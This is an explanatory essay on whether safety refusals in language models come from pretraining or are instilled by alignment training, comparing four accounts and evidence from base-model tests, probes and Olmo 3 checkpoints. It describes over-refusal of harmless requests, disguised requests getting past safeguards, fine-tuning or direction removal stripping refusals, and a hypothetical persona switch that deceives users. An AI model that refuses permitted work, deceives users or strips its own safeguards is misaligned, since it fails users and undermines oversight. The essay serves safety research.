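# Is safety behavior in language models elicited from pretraining or instilled by alignment training?

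## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and they refuse some requests, including requests for instructions for building a weapon or for help defrauding a relative. Developers train this behavior deliberately, late in a model's development, mostly with examples and ratings of good answers. By then the model has already processed an enormous amount of text, which can include crime novels, legal codes, forum moderators' warnings and, in recent years, transcripts of other assistants refusing requests. It is therefore unclear how much the late training teaches and how much it brings out something the model had already learned.

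The question matters in practice to people who build or regulate language models, because if safety training only shifts the balance between behaviors the model already had, a little further training might shift it back. But a behavior's origin alone doesn't show how well it will hold up.

### How developers make an assistant

The longest stage is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model.

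In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, so the sizes of the stages can be compared. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining, a late stage on a smaller and more carefully selected mix, used 100 billion, and training the model to handle long documents used another 50 or 100 billion. Post-training then turned the base model into an assistant. For the larger model, all the training up to the finished base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same sequence for a different open model.

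Post-training has several steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on example requests paired with the answers the developer wants. Preference training uses judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers either use these judgments to build a score that reinforcement learning then maximizes, or adjust the model on the pairs directly, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Safety training is the part of post-training that concerns harmful requests.

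In 2022, OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT with an early version of the recipe, which used human demonstrations, then human rankings, then reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggested in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that this process "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. This is an early statement of the elicitation view, but it concerns instruction following in general. On the same page, OpenAI described getting models to refuse certain instructions reliably as an open research problem.

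A base model will not necessarily fulfil a request. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example that GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as though the request were one line in a list on a web page. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* (2025) points out that a question may likewise produce more questions, because the training text contains lists of questions. But if the text looks like a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the likeliest continuation is an assistant's reply. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes base models in this setting as already usable, if rudimentary, assistants. On this account, the model has learned to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training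 refines one of them.

Many recent base models have already trained on assistant dialogues, which complicates nearly all the evidence on this subject. The Olmo 3 team deliberately included example conversations from an earlier SFT dataset in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a midtraining recipe that includes records of AI agents at work. Even when developers don't add such data deliberately, the web text may contain outputs of other models. For this reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's old davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model but does not assume the same of Llama or Mistral. A base model's refusal may therefore come from ordinary human writing or from this AI-generated text.

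### Four parts of safety behavior

Suppose a user types, "Write a sick note from a doctor I never saw, so I can take Friday off." If the assistant declines, its refusal has at least four parts.

The first concept is harm recognition. As the model processes the request, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. The model has harm recognition, in the sense used here, if these activations differ from those for a harmless request, such as "Write a polite email asking my manager for Friday off," in a way that also separates other harmful requests from other harmless ones. The term does not imply that the model understands or disapproves of the harm, or that it will respond in any particular way.

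The model must then connect that internal difference to a refusal, and the connection can fail. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined trained chat models' activations at two points in the input. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. At the end of the input, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. The team also shifted the activations and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. For harmless requests, a shift along the harmfulness difference tended to change the answer from "no" to "yes". A shift along the refusal difference mostly left this answer unchanged, although it produced refusals elsewhere. So a model can encode that the sick note is a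 forgery and write it anyway. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found the same gap during the answer. Some disguised requests did not register as harmful when the model read them, but the harm signal reappeared while it was writing the harmful text, too late to stop it.

How a model words a refusal is separate from whether it refuses. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is a refusal, and so is an offer to help draft an honest message to the manager. A base model may decline more clumsily, for instance by claiming it does not know how to write notes. Stock apologies matter mainly because researchers often count refusals by searching for them.

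The policy on what counts as harmful comes last. One developer may prohibit every forged medical document, while another may allow one if the user says it is a prop for a school play. Web text cannot determine where a particular company will draw this line. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that its procedure aligned models with the preferences of its hired labelers and researchers, with some influence from customers. Some developers now give the policy its own training step. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, lists "charter alignment" alongside SFT and DPO.

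### Elicited or instilled

Safety behavior is elicited if the base model could already produce it and training, or context, makes it the default. It is instilled if it depends on a link or mechanism that the base model lacked and training built. This distinction is imprecise without a limit on what counts as "could already produce". A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of words, so in the strict sense it could already produce almost anything.

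Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a practical limit: what the model can reach with a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Behavior it produces stably under ordinary sampling lies in a "basin". Behavior that turns up only after many tries lies in a "tail". Their mathematics concerns training that rewards some answers while penalizing distance from the base model. At the optimum of such training, the odds of refusing rather than complying are

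$$\log\frac{q(\text{refuse})}{q(\text{comply})}=\log\frac{p_0(\text{refuse})}{p_0(\text{comply})}+\frac{R(\text{refuse})-R(\text{comply})}{\beta}$$

where p₀ is the base model's probability, q the trained model's, R the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Training adds a fixed push to whatever odds the base model started with. Take some invented numbers. If the base model refuses the sick note one time in a hundred, a push that multiplies the odds by about 9,800 brings refusal to 99 in a hundred. Apply the same push to a model that refuses one time in a million and it ends up refusing about one time in a hundred. On paper both models always had the behavior, but a user would notice the change in only one of them.

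Default behavior alone cannot show whether training elicited an ability or taught it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before fine-tuning. They propose measuring how much generally useful structure the model absorbs during training. For each training example, they take the model's prediction error just before it trains on that example and subtract the finished model's average error on new examples. The sum of these differences estimates the absorbed structure in bits. They expect this total to scale differently with the amount of data for elicitation than for teaching. They also warn that learning the format of an answer can cause a quick early improvement that has little to do with acquiring the ability. This warning applies to refusals because a model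 can learn the format of an apology.

These tests can come out differently for each part of the behavior:

| Part | What one would see if training elicited it | What one would see if training instilled it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm recognition | The base model's activations already separate the forged note from the honest email | The separation appears only after safety training |
| Link to refusal | The base model declines the note in some ordinary context, and the same internal route drives refusals after training | The base model separates the two requests internally, but no ordinary context leads it to decline |
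| Wording | Samples from the base model already contain the assistant's usual phrases | The phrases appear only once training examples supply them |
| Policy | The base model declines roughly the same requests as the trained one | The boundary follows the developer's rules even where they depart from common opinion |

A mixed result is possible, with recognition coming from pretraining and the exact policy from the developer. Much of the disagreement between the competing accounts is about the link between the two.

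A failed attempt at elicitation also provides some evidence, though it is limited. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model before its developers turned to SFT on safety examples. None of the attempts reversed the model's compliance with harmful requests. In one, the training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model still refused none of 16 test requests. The paper's explanation is that DPO's metrics compare two prewritten answers, whereas behavior depends on the first token the model produces on its own, and this model strongly favored complying. Refusal was evidently not easy to elicit from this model. But 16 requests is a small test, and another training method might have elicited refusal where DPO did not.

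A model that refuses in some contexts does not necessarily refuse by default. In the comments on *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, a 2024 LessWrong post, one participant reports testing Pythia 12B, an older open base model. With a prompt that only marked the user and assistant turns, it refused 13% of harmful requests. When a sentence describing a helpful, polite assistant was added at the start, the same model refused all of them, often by claiming to be incompetent. Another commenter remarks that a base model would presumably predict a "henchman" to be less scrupulous than an "assistant". Such refusals are hard to rely on because a base model can continue the text of either character, and whoever writes the prompt chooses which. They show that alignment training had something to work with, but a safeguard has to work even when a stranger arranges the context differently, and they do not show that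 the model would refuse then.

### Depth and durability

Depth is how much a behavior depends on, either within the model or within the answer. Within the model, refusal may depend on many components or on a few. Within the answer, a model may refuse only because its first few words are an apology, and if the answer opens some other way, little makes the model return to refusing. Researchers call safety behavior "shallow" when it depends on only a few components or on the first few words. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) collects earlier estimates of how concentrated safety behavior is inside models. One study traced it in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Another attributed over 90% of the causal effect to as few as 5% of neurons.

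Durability is how much later training a behavior survives. One simple measure is the drop in refusal rate over a further stage of training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) measures this drop in two versions of a model, one trained on web text in the last stretch of pretraining and the other on safety-related text. Starting from matched SFT checkpoints, DPO on ordinary human chat preferences lowered the refusal rate by 9.1 percentage points in the web version and 6.8 in the safety version. The difference is modest, but refusal rates measured before DPO would not have shown it.

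Depth and durability may often go together, but neither guarantees the other. Suppose refusal of the sick note depends on one small component. A later round of training on arithmetic might never disturb that component, and the refusals would survive. A refusal spread across hundreds of components could still disappear after training on examples of compliance, because such training can adjust all of those components at once. Durability always depends on the particular later training, whereas researchers can test depth on a finished model by altering its activations or the opening of its answer. The parts of safety behavior can also differ in durability. When Zhao and colleagues examined models after fine-tuning had reversed their refusals, the internal signal of harmfulness was largely unchanged, so recognition of harm had outlasted its link to refusal.

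### The measures

The refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines, which researchers usually measure by searching its answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The unsafe-answer rate is the share of answers that a judge, typically another language model, classifies as harmful. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, often disguised to get past safeguards, that result in a harmful answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations to predict a property, here whether the request was harmful.

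Refusal and unsafe-answer rates may not add up to 100%, because some answers are neither refusals nor unsafe. Such answers are most common in base models, which may repeat the sick-note request or produce nonsense. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports both rates because searching for refusal phrases doesn't show whether an answer is coherent or harmful.

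A low attack success rate can also come with more refusals of harmless requests. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B a round of SFT that included safety examples, attack success on one set of harmful prompts fell from 65.5% to 34.3%, but refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 6.0% to 59.6%. A good part of the change was that the model refused more of everything that looked suspicious, and we can't distinguish this from learning to recognize harmful requests using the attack success rate alone.

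A successful probe shows that information about harm is available in a model's activations, but the model may not use that information when it answers. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

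## The competing accounts and what each predicts

Researchers have offered four main accounts of how safety training changes a base model. In all four, most of the model's capabilities come from pretraining, including most of those it would need to do harm. The accounts differ on what safety training must add for the model to refuse a request such as forging a sick note: a format, a choice between two answers, a particular character, or a new internal control.

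### Alignment as format

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this account, alignment mostly gets a base model to write like a helpful assistant rather than in the style of a forum argument or a screenplay. If that is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

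"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by giving a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. Most of the examples came from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. People who compared answers to 300 prompts judged the model's at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time.

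Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples concerned toxic or malicious requests, and their answers partly or fully rejected the request and explained why. The finished model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. This is a poor result on the prompts that matter most for safety. Still, 13 examples is very few if refusal had to be taught from nothing. But the analysis includes no comparison with the same model trained without them, so some of the safe answers may come more from the base model, or from the courteous tone of the other 987 examples.

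Critics have objected that post-training adds real ability on some tasks. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples. Accuracy followed a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where D is the number of examples and b is a fitted constant. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more.

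Their results also cast doubt on preference comparisons, the kind of evidence LIMA relied on, because a judge can prefer an answer for its style even when the answer is wrong. A Llama-3 8B model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples solved 14.7% of a set of grade-school math problems, while one trained on 1,000 math examples solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time.

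A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the math ability was latent all along, and this is where critics complain that "superficial" is too vague to test. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to fix that with a definition from information theory. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

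$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Here T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights, and P is any program that can use those weights. The complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target score. Such a program can include a prompt, a set of fine-tuning examples or a small set of added weights, so their sizes are directly comparable. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one with a pretrained model.

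On the same kind of math problems, the tested base models started below 30%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%, and much larger ones hardly improved on that. This partly reconciles the two sides, since a little information can produce most of the performance while the last few points may require far more.

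By this measure, post-training shortens the program needed to reach performance that pretraining already made possible. The base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed programs of about 6.2 gigabytes before its math performance leveled off. After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that some of this drop may have occurred because post-training included the training data for the same math test. Their figures are upper bounds, because no general procedure can find the shortest program, and they decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial.

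They did not measure the task complexity of refusal, and a low value would not settle where refusal comes from. Task complexity measures how much information training has to add, and a new mechanism may not need much. A short program could bring out refusals the base model was already prone to, or it could install a small new link between recognizing harm and apologizing.

### Safety as a choice between two answers

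Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that safety is easier to analyze than alignment in general. When a model fails at a math problem, it may lack the knowledge or present it badly. Harmful requests don't raise this difficulty, because a model that can fulfil one must already have the necessary knowledge and reasoning. Li and Kim therefore start from a capable but unsafe model. They propose that safety training teaches this model whether to fulfil or refuse a request, and gives it "a simple refusal mechanism with reserved options". These options are stock refusals, such as citing safety guidelines or mentioning being an AI.

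This amounts to an implicit yes-or-no classification. Li and Kim infer that a small part of the network should be enough to perform it, and their experiments on individual neurons support this. They also use the idea to explain why disguised requests get past safeguards. In their view, current training makes the model's choice last for only a limited number of tokens, and such requests would succeed less often if the model made the choice again at every token. Shallowness would then be a fault of current methods that better training could fix.

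The hypothesis also makes a prediction about activations. Li and Kim compared a model's activations on a harmful request alone with its activations when the request was followed by the start of a refusal or the start of a compliant answer. In safety-trained Llama models, the activations for the request alone were closer to those for the refusal. In models trained only to follow instructions, they were closer to those for the compliant answer. Li and Kim describe this evidence as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right because a model about to refuse will probably resemble one that has begun refusing, whatever produced the tendency. The comparison models had also been through instruction training, so the result shows what safety training adds to an assistant and is only weak evidence about base models.

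The argument also doesn't show that an unsafe model recognizes harm, only that it knows how to do it. A model could write a convincing doctor's note without internally distinguishing between forging one and drafting a genuine one. The hypothesis therefore leaves open whether safety training teaches the model to recognize harm or teaches it to refuse what it already learned to recognize as harmful in pretraining.

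### The assistant as a character

The persona selection model explains refusal by who the assistant is. Marks and colleagues argue that the traits of the character that post-training selects and refines largely determine how the assistant behaves. A strict version treats fine-tuning as an update on evidence, in the manner of Bayes' rule:

$$P(c\mid D)\propto P(c)\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i,c)$$

Here c is a possible character, P(c) is the weight the base model gives it, and D is the training data, made up of requests xᵢ and answers yᵢ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model gives odds of one to four for a scrupulous assistant over an obliging one. The scrupulous assistant would decline to write the forged sick note 90% of the time and the obliging one 10%. Each training example in which the assistant declines therefore multiplies the odds by nine, and two such examples raise the probability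 of the scrupulous character to about 95%.

That character would presumably also decline to help with insurance fraud, though none of the examples involved it. Like LIMA, the persona account implies that a few examples can have a large effect, but for a different reason. By the same arithmetic, two examples of the assistant writing the forged note would restore the original odds and also make the assistant more likely to help with fraud.

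Evidence from inside models supports this account. Many features (patterns of activation that represent a concept) keep their meaning after alignment training. One study cited in the essay found an "Assistant Axis" in model activations. The axis already existed in base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pretraining may simply be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find mostly inherited ones.

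Proponents of the persona account have doubts about how complete it is. Some features appear only after post-training. In one study these made up under 1% of the total, but some relate to refusal, which makes the account harder to apply to safety. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on producing a biological weapon, with no dialogue around it. A pure simulator of text would have continued the document, but the model changed the subject every time. The assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, or training may have changed something in the model that isn't part of any character.

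The essay describes a range of views. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the character. On the "shoggoth" view, the network has its own goals and the assistant is a mask. A "router" view falls between these, with a simple learned mechanism picking which character answers. For example, if developers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer questions about them by switching to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. No character would be lying, but the user would still be deceived. Refusals could work in a similar way, in which case studying the refusing character would not reveal when the switch happens.

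Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to imitate and so no characters to select. If developers keep expanding this kind of training for language models, it might also build behavior that no character explains. Marks and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they reply that most post-training still consists of conversations, which a model can fit most easily by reusing characters it already has. They also report their impression that the account did not become worse at predicting behavior during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. The studies they cite on whether post-training teaches anything new have mixed results. In one, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data. In another, small models appeared to learn to solve chess puzzles from scratch.

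Another worry is that a theory with so many characters to choose from can explain almost any result after the fact, so predictions that could fail test the theory better. One such prediction is that adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data will improve the final assistant.

### Refusal as an added control

Several papers from 2026 defend what could be called the added-control view. On this view, pretraining already gives the model an understanding of harm, but the base model lacks a mechanism that makes this understanding control its answers.

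*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) divides a model's behavior into detecting a concept, routing it to a type of response, and generating the response. Frank argues that post-training installs the routing and leaves the knowledge in place. The paper tests this on political censorship in Chinese models, where it is easy to check what a model could have said. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English but refused questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong in Chinese. Yi-1.5-9B's activations distinguished sensitive questions from ordinary ones, but the model refused none of the sensitive ones in English, which Frank takes as detection without routing.

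Because these examples mostly compare finished models from different companies, they are better evidence that routing is separate from detection than of when routing arose. Frank also calls the three stages a descriptive framework, which other internal arrangements could fit equally well. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) describes a more concrete mechanism. In Qwen3-8B, a detection signal forms in the middle layers, one attention head passes it on, and other heads amplify it, pushing the model toward refusal. The paper reports this organization in Qwen, Phi and Gemma models, for harmful requests as well as censorship, but does not claim that it holds for all alignment behavior.

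The claim about origin comes from *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which followed Olmo 3 through its published training stages. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining and survived post-training, while the mechanism that controls refusal was largely new, with only a weak forerunner in the base model. This mechanism depended mostly on a narrow signal of harm and made little use of the broader representation behind the model's judgments of right and wrong. That would explain why refusal is so easy to remove, since deleting the mechanism leaves the moral representation untouched.

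The pattern does not hold in every model. In Llama 3.1, refusal drew on moral content more broadly, and removing it lowered the accuracy of the model's moral judgments from 75% to about 60%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers, could be argued into or out of some refusals. Reblitz-Richardson compared the base and trained versions of refusal only in Olmo 3, which refused about 17% of the most severe requests on one test. Because Olmo 3 refused so rarely, the comparison is weak evidence about refusal in general.

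The added-control view and the persona account may also be partly compatible. A network could use a new control to carry out a scrupulous character's decisions, and Marks and colleagues allow that training might add something like a content filter without contradicting their account. The two views can be tested against each other in the base model. The persona account predicts a working link from harm to refusal whenever the context calls for a scrupulous character, while the added-control view predicts at most a weak one.

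### Where the predictions differ

A probe that finds harm recognition in a base model does little to separate the four accounts, because all of them allow for it. Transferring a refusal direction from an alignment-trained model is more informative. This direction is the average difference between the trained model's activations on harmful and on harmless requests. If researchers add it to a base model's activations and the base model refuses coherently, then the base model already had at least the later part of the mechanism that produces refusals.

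All four accounts are consistent with fine-tuning easily reversing safety behavior, so distinguishing them requires looking at what else changes along with the refusals. Changing the pretraining data matters most for the persona account, because it could alter which characters the model learns before safety training starts. The original papers address only some of these cases, and the other entries below are inferences from their accounts.

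| Evidence | Superficial alignment | Superficial safety alignment | Persona selection | Added control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model behavior | A prompt or a few examples bring out refusals in an assistant's format | A capable model tends to comply until safety training teaches it to choose | Refusals depend on the character the context suggests | The model may register harm but seldom refuses because of it |
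| Probes | Knowledge about harm is already readable in the base model | No firm prediction for base models; safety training creates a lean toward refusal | Harm and character traits are both readable, and training reuses them | Harm is readable before training, but the refusal decision mostly appears afterward |
| Transferred directions | A trained model's direction should bring out a format the base model already has | No firm prediction, since the hypothesis starts from an unsafe model of any kind | The direction should work if it moves the base model toward a scrupulous character | The direction should have little effect, because the base model lacks most of the control |
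| Reversal by fine-tuning | A few examples restore another format, and knowledge survives | Refusals fail when training alters a small set of critical units; protecting those units should help | Examples of compliance change the character, so other traits shift too | Refusals disappear while harm recognition and moral judgment largely survive |
| Changed pretraining data | Removing knowledge limits what the model can do, with less effect on its manner | Removing dangerous knowledge leaves less to refuse; the choice still needs training | More examples of well-behaved AI make the trained assistant safer | Better data may sharpen harm recognition, but refusal still needs a trained link |

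## How base models answer harmful requests, with and without examples

The most direct way to find out whether a base model can refuse is to send it harmful requests and read the answers. The results are mixed and depend heavily on what else is in the prompt. They complicate the usual assumption that base models cannot refuse, which would make sense if these models simply continued web pages. Arditi and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on refusal directions, described refusal as a behavior that models develop only in fine-tuning.

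### Refusals without any examples

In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Connor Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (B stands for billion parameters). On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for chat versions of the same models. Base and chat models both refused 3% of harmless requests.

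The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. The 3% matters as much as the 48% because base models produce a good deal of confused text, and a model that apologized at random would refuse both kinds of request equally often. The gap shows that these models were selective. It is less certain that they were responding to harm itself, because the two sets of requests probably differed in vocabulary as well as in purpose.

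The team counted refusals crudely, by searching only the opening words of each answer for stock refusal phrases. This method misses refusals that open with something like "Forging a note is fraud", which base models may write more often because they have a less uniform style. It also counts as refusals answers that apologize and then help, and answers in which the model only claims not to know how. The team checked the answers by hand. The remaining 52% of answers, which were not counted as refusals, did not all comply with the request.

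The format of the prompt is a bigger problem. A chat model is trained on a particular layout that separates the user's words from its own, but a base model isn't, so the experimenter has to choose one. Qwen's base model worked with the layout of its chat version. Gemma's mostly repeated the request or rambled until Kissane and colleagues added colons and changed the label on the answering side from "model" to "assistant". For LLaMA, they removed an opening sentence normally given to its chat version, Vicuna, because that sentence describes a helpful and polite assistant and might have given the base model too much help. Even the word "assistant" gives some help, since it suggests who is about to speak. They warn that small edits to a prompt can change a base model's answers considerably, and they advise against relying on the exact rates.

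In a test of Pythia 12B reported in the post's comments, adding Vicuna's opening sentence to the prompt raised refusals of harmful requests from 13% to 100%. That increase, which required no change to the weights, is larger than the average gap between the base and chat models in the main experiment. But the comment gives no refusal rate for harmless requests under the new prompt, and many of the refusals were claims of incompetence. A model that claimed incompetence in response to every request would also have scored 100%. The test shows that context can strongly affect how often a base model refuses, but not how well Pythia could tell harmful requests from harmless ones in that context.

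### What the pretraining text may already contain

The Pythia test was a reply to a reader who suspected that the models in the main experiment were not really base models because their developers had given them some safety tuning before release. Nobody in the discussion produced evidence of this. Other commenters suggested less drastic ways refusals could have entered the pretraining data.

The most obvious possible source of base models' refusals is chatbot text in the pretraining data. Such text, including refusals, has spread across the web since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and some developers add it deliberately. According to the technical report for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, its developers used earlier Qwen models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. They also mixed in instruction data, as they had for previous Qwen models. They may well have prepared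 Qwen 1.5's data the same way, though they disclosed less about it.

Filtering pretraining data could make a base model refuse more often even if the data contained no chatbot text. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe content. If this removed many passages in which somebody answers a harmful request, passages in which somebody declines would make up a larger share of the remaining data. One commenter first suggested that filtering explained most of the refusals, but withdrew the suggestion after considering LLaMA 1.

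If Qwen's base model refuses because its pretraining data included thousands of ChatGPT refusals, then safety training instilled the behavior in another company's model, and Qwen acquired it through pretraining. Later training would still elicit refusal from Qwen, but this would not show that ordinary human writing is enough to produce it.

LLaMA 1 is the main evidence that some selective refusal can arise without chatbot transcripts in the training data. Its web text dates from before ChatGPT's release, and its other sources, such as books and code, made up less than a tenth of the mix and were unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. The three base models refused an average of 3% of harmless requests, so LLaMA 1 can't have refused more than about 10% of them, and general confusion doesn't explain the result. Kissane and colleagues also cite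 earlier work by Qi and colleagues in which the base version of Llama 2 7B, trained on text up to September 2022, refused as well.

But LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, unlike those of an assistant such as Vicuna, which gave long moral explanations. The Qwen and Gemma base models often sounded much like their chat versions. Moving internal directions between base and chat models also worked less well for LLaMA than for the other two, which suggests that fine-tuning changed LLaMA more. We would expect these results if human text supplies a rough tendency to decline and chatbot text supplies the familiar wording, and perhaps much of the mechanism too.

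The lack of chatbot text isn't the only explanation, because LLaMA 1 was also less capable than the newer models and was trained with older methods. A comparison with only one such model can't separate the effects of these differences. The reason for LLaMA's refusals is also uncertain. People online often say they can't help because they don't know how, and a model could learn from this that helpers sometimes decline, particularly when a request is strange. The model would then link certain requests to refusal, but more because helpers lack the knowledge than because the requests are harmful.

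### Olmo 3 from base model to assistant

A keyword count can't show how often a base model gives real help with a harmful request. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured this across twelve published versions of Olmo 3 7B. It used two collections of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, label each final answer safe or unsafe. The branches trained from the base model include Instruct, an ordinary assistant, and Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

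| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning (final) | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning (final) | 7.6% | 15.3% |

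Nearly all of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning. DPO then made both branches somewhat less safe. Reinforcement learning had mixed effects. It brought Think below its SFT rate on SORRY-Bench but left Instruct slightly less safe on AILuminate than DPO had. Some of the small differences are noise. Two runs of the Instruct SFT version with the same settings scored 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, so the final Instruct model is not detectably worse than the SFT version on that test. However, its rate on AILuminate doubled, which is too large a change to attribute to noise of that size.

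The 61% in the first row is the share of answers judged safe, which includes answers that wander off the subject, so it is not a refusal rate. The results also depend on the judge. SORRY-Bench's own judge classified 55.4% of the base model's answers as fulfilling the request, compared with 24.1% of the final Instruct model's. Training reduced the rate of unsafe answers by a factor of ten on the first measure, but reduced the rate of fulfilled requests by a factor of only a little over two.

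The base model received each request as plain text to continue, while the later versions received it in a chat format, so the drop from 39.0% to 3.0% reflects the change in format as well as the training. Olmo 3's base model had also already seen example conversations in midtraining, and the 39.0% figure might have been different without them.

Reinforcement learning alone can raise or lower the base model's rate of unsafe answers. The developers trained five more versions, called RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without the usual supervised stage. Rewards for following instructions lowered the rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench to 10.3%, and rewards for coding lowered it to 25.7%. Rewards for general tasks raised it to 55.7%, well above the base model's rate. The instruction-following result could mean that a reward with no particular focus on harm brought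 out refusals the base model was already prone to. It could also mean that the model learned to satisfy the form of a request without giving much useful content, and unsafe-answer rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

### A prompt in place of training

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt and continue it, which researchers call in-context learning. This can turn a base model into an assistant without changing its weights. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic did this by placing 14 fictional conversations between a person and an AI, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's request. Two team members had written the conversations informally before the team built any of its tests.

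None of the 14 conversations showed the AI refusing to help with something dangerous, resisting manipulation or objecting to unsavory behavior. The models often avoided harmful behavior anyway, which the team attributed to the "personality" the prompt gave the AI.

This supports elicitation. The models' training text, mostly filtered web pages and books from 2021 or earlier, predates ChatGPT and so could not have included its refusals, and the prompt didn't demonstrate refusal either. The models must therefore have learned largely from pretraining that a courteous, knowledgeable helper declines to assist with harm, as the persona account predicts. The main weakness is that the team's tests for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness scored how accurately a model chose the better response, which is easier than writing one. The prompt's benefit on these tests grew with model size, from 13 million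 to 52 billion parameters.

Askell and colleagues also found a way to make the prompt's effect permanent, which they called context distillation. They trained a model without the prompt to give the same predictions that it would have given with it:

$$\min_\theta\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,P_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here C is the prompt, X is the text that follows, P₀ is the original model and P_θ is the model in training. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' predictions differ. This is close to a pure case of elicitation, since the only training targets are the base model's own predictions in a different context. It shows that training can make behavior from one context the default, although ordinary safety training uses other targets and may do more.

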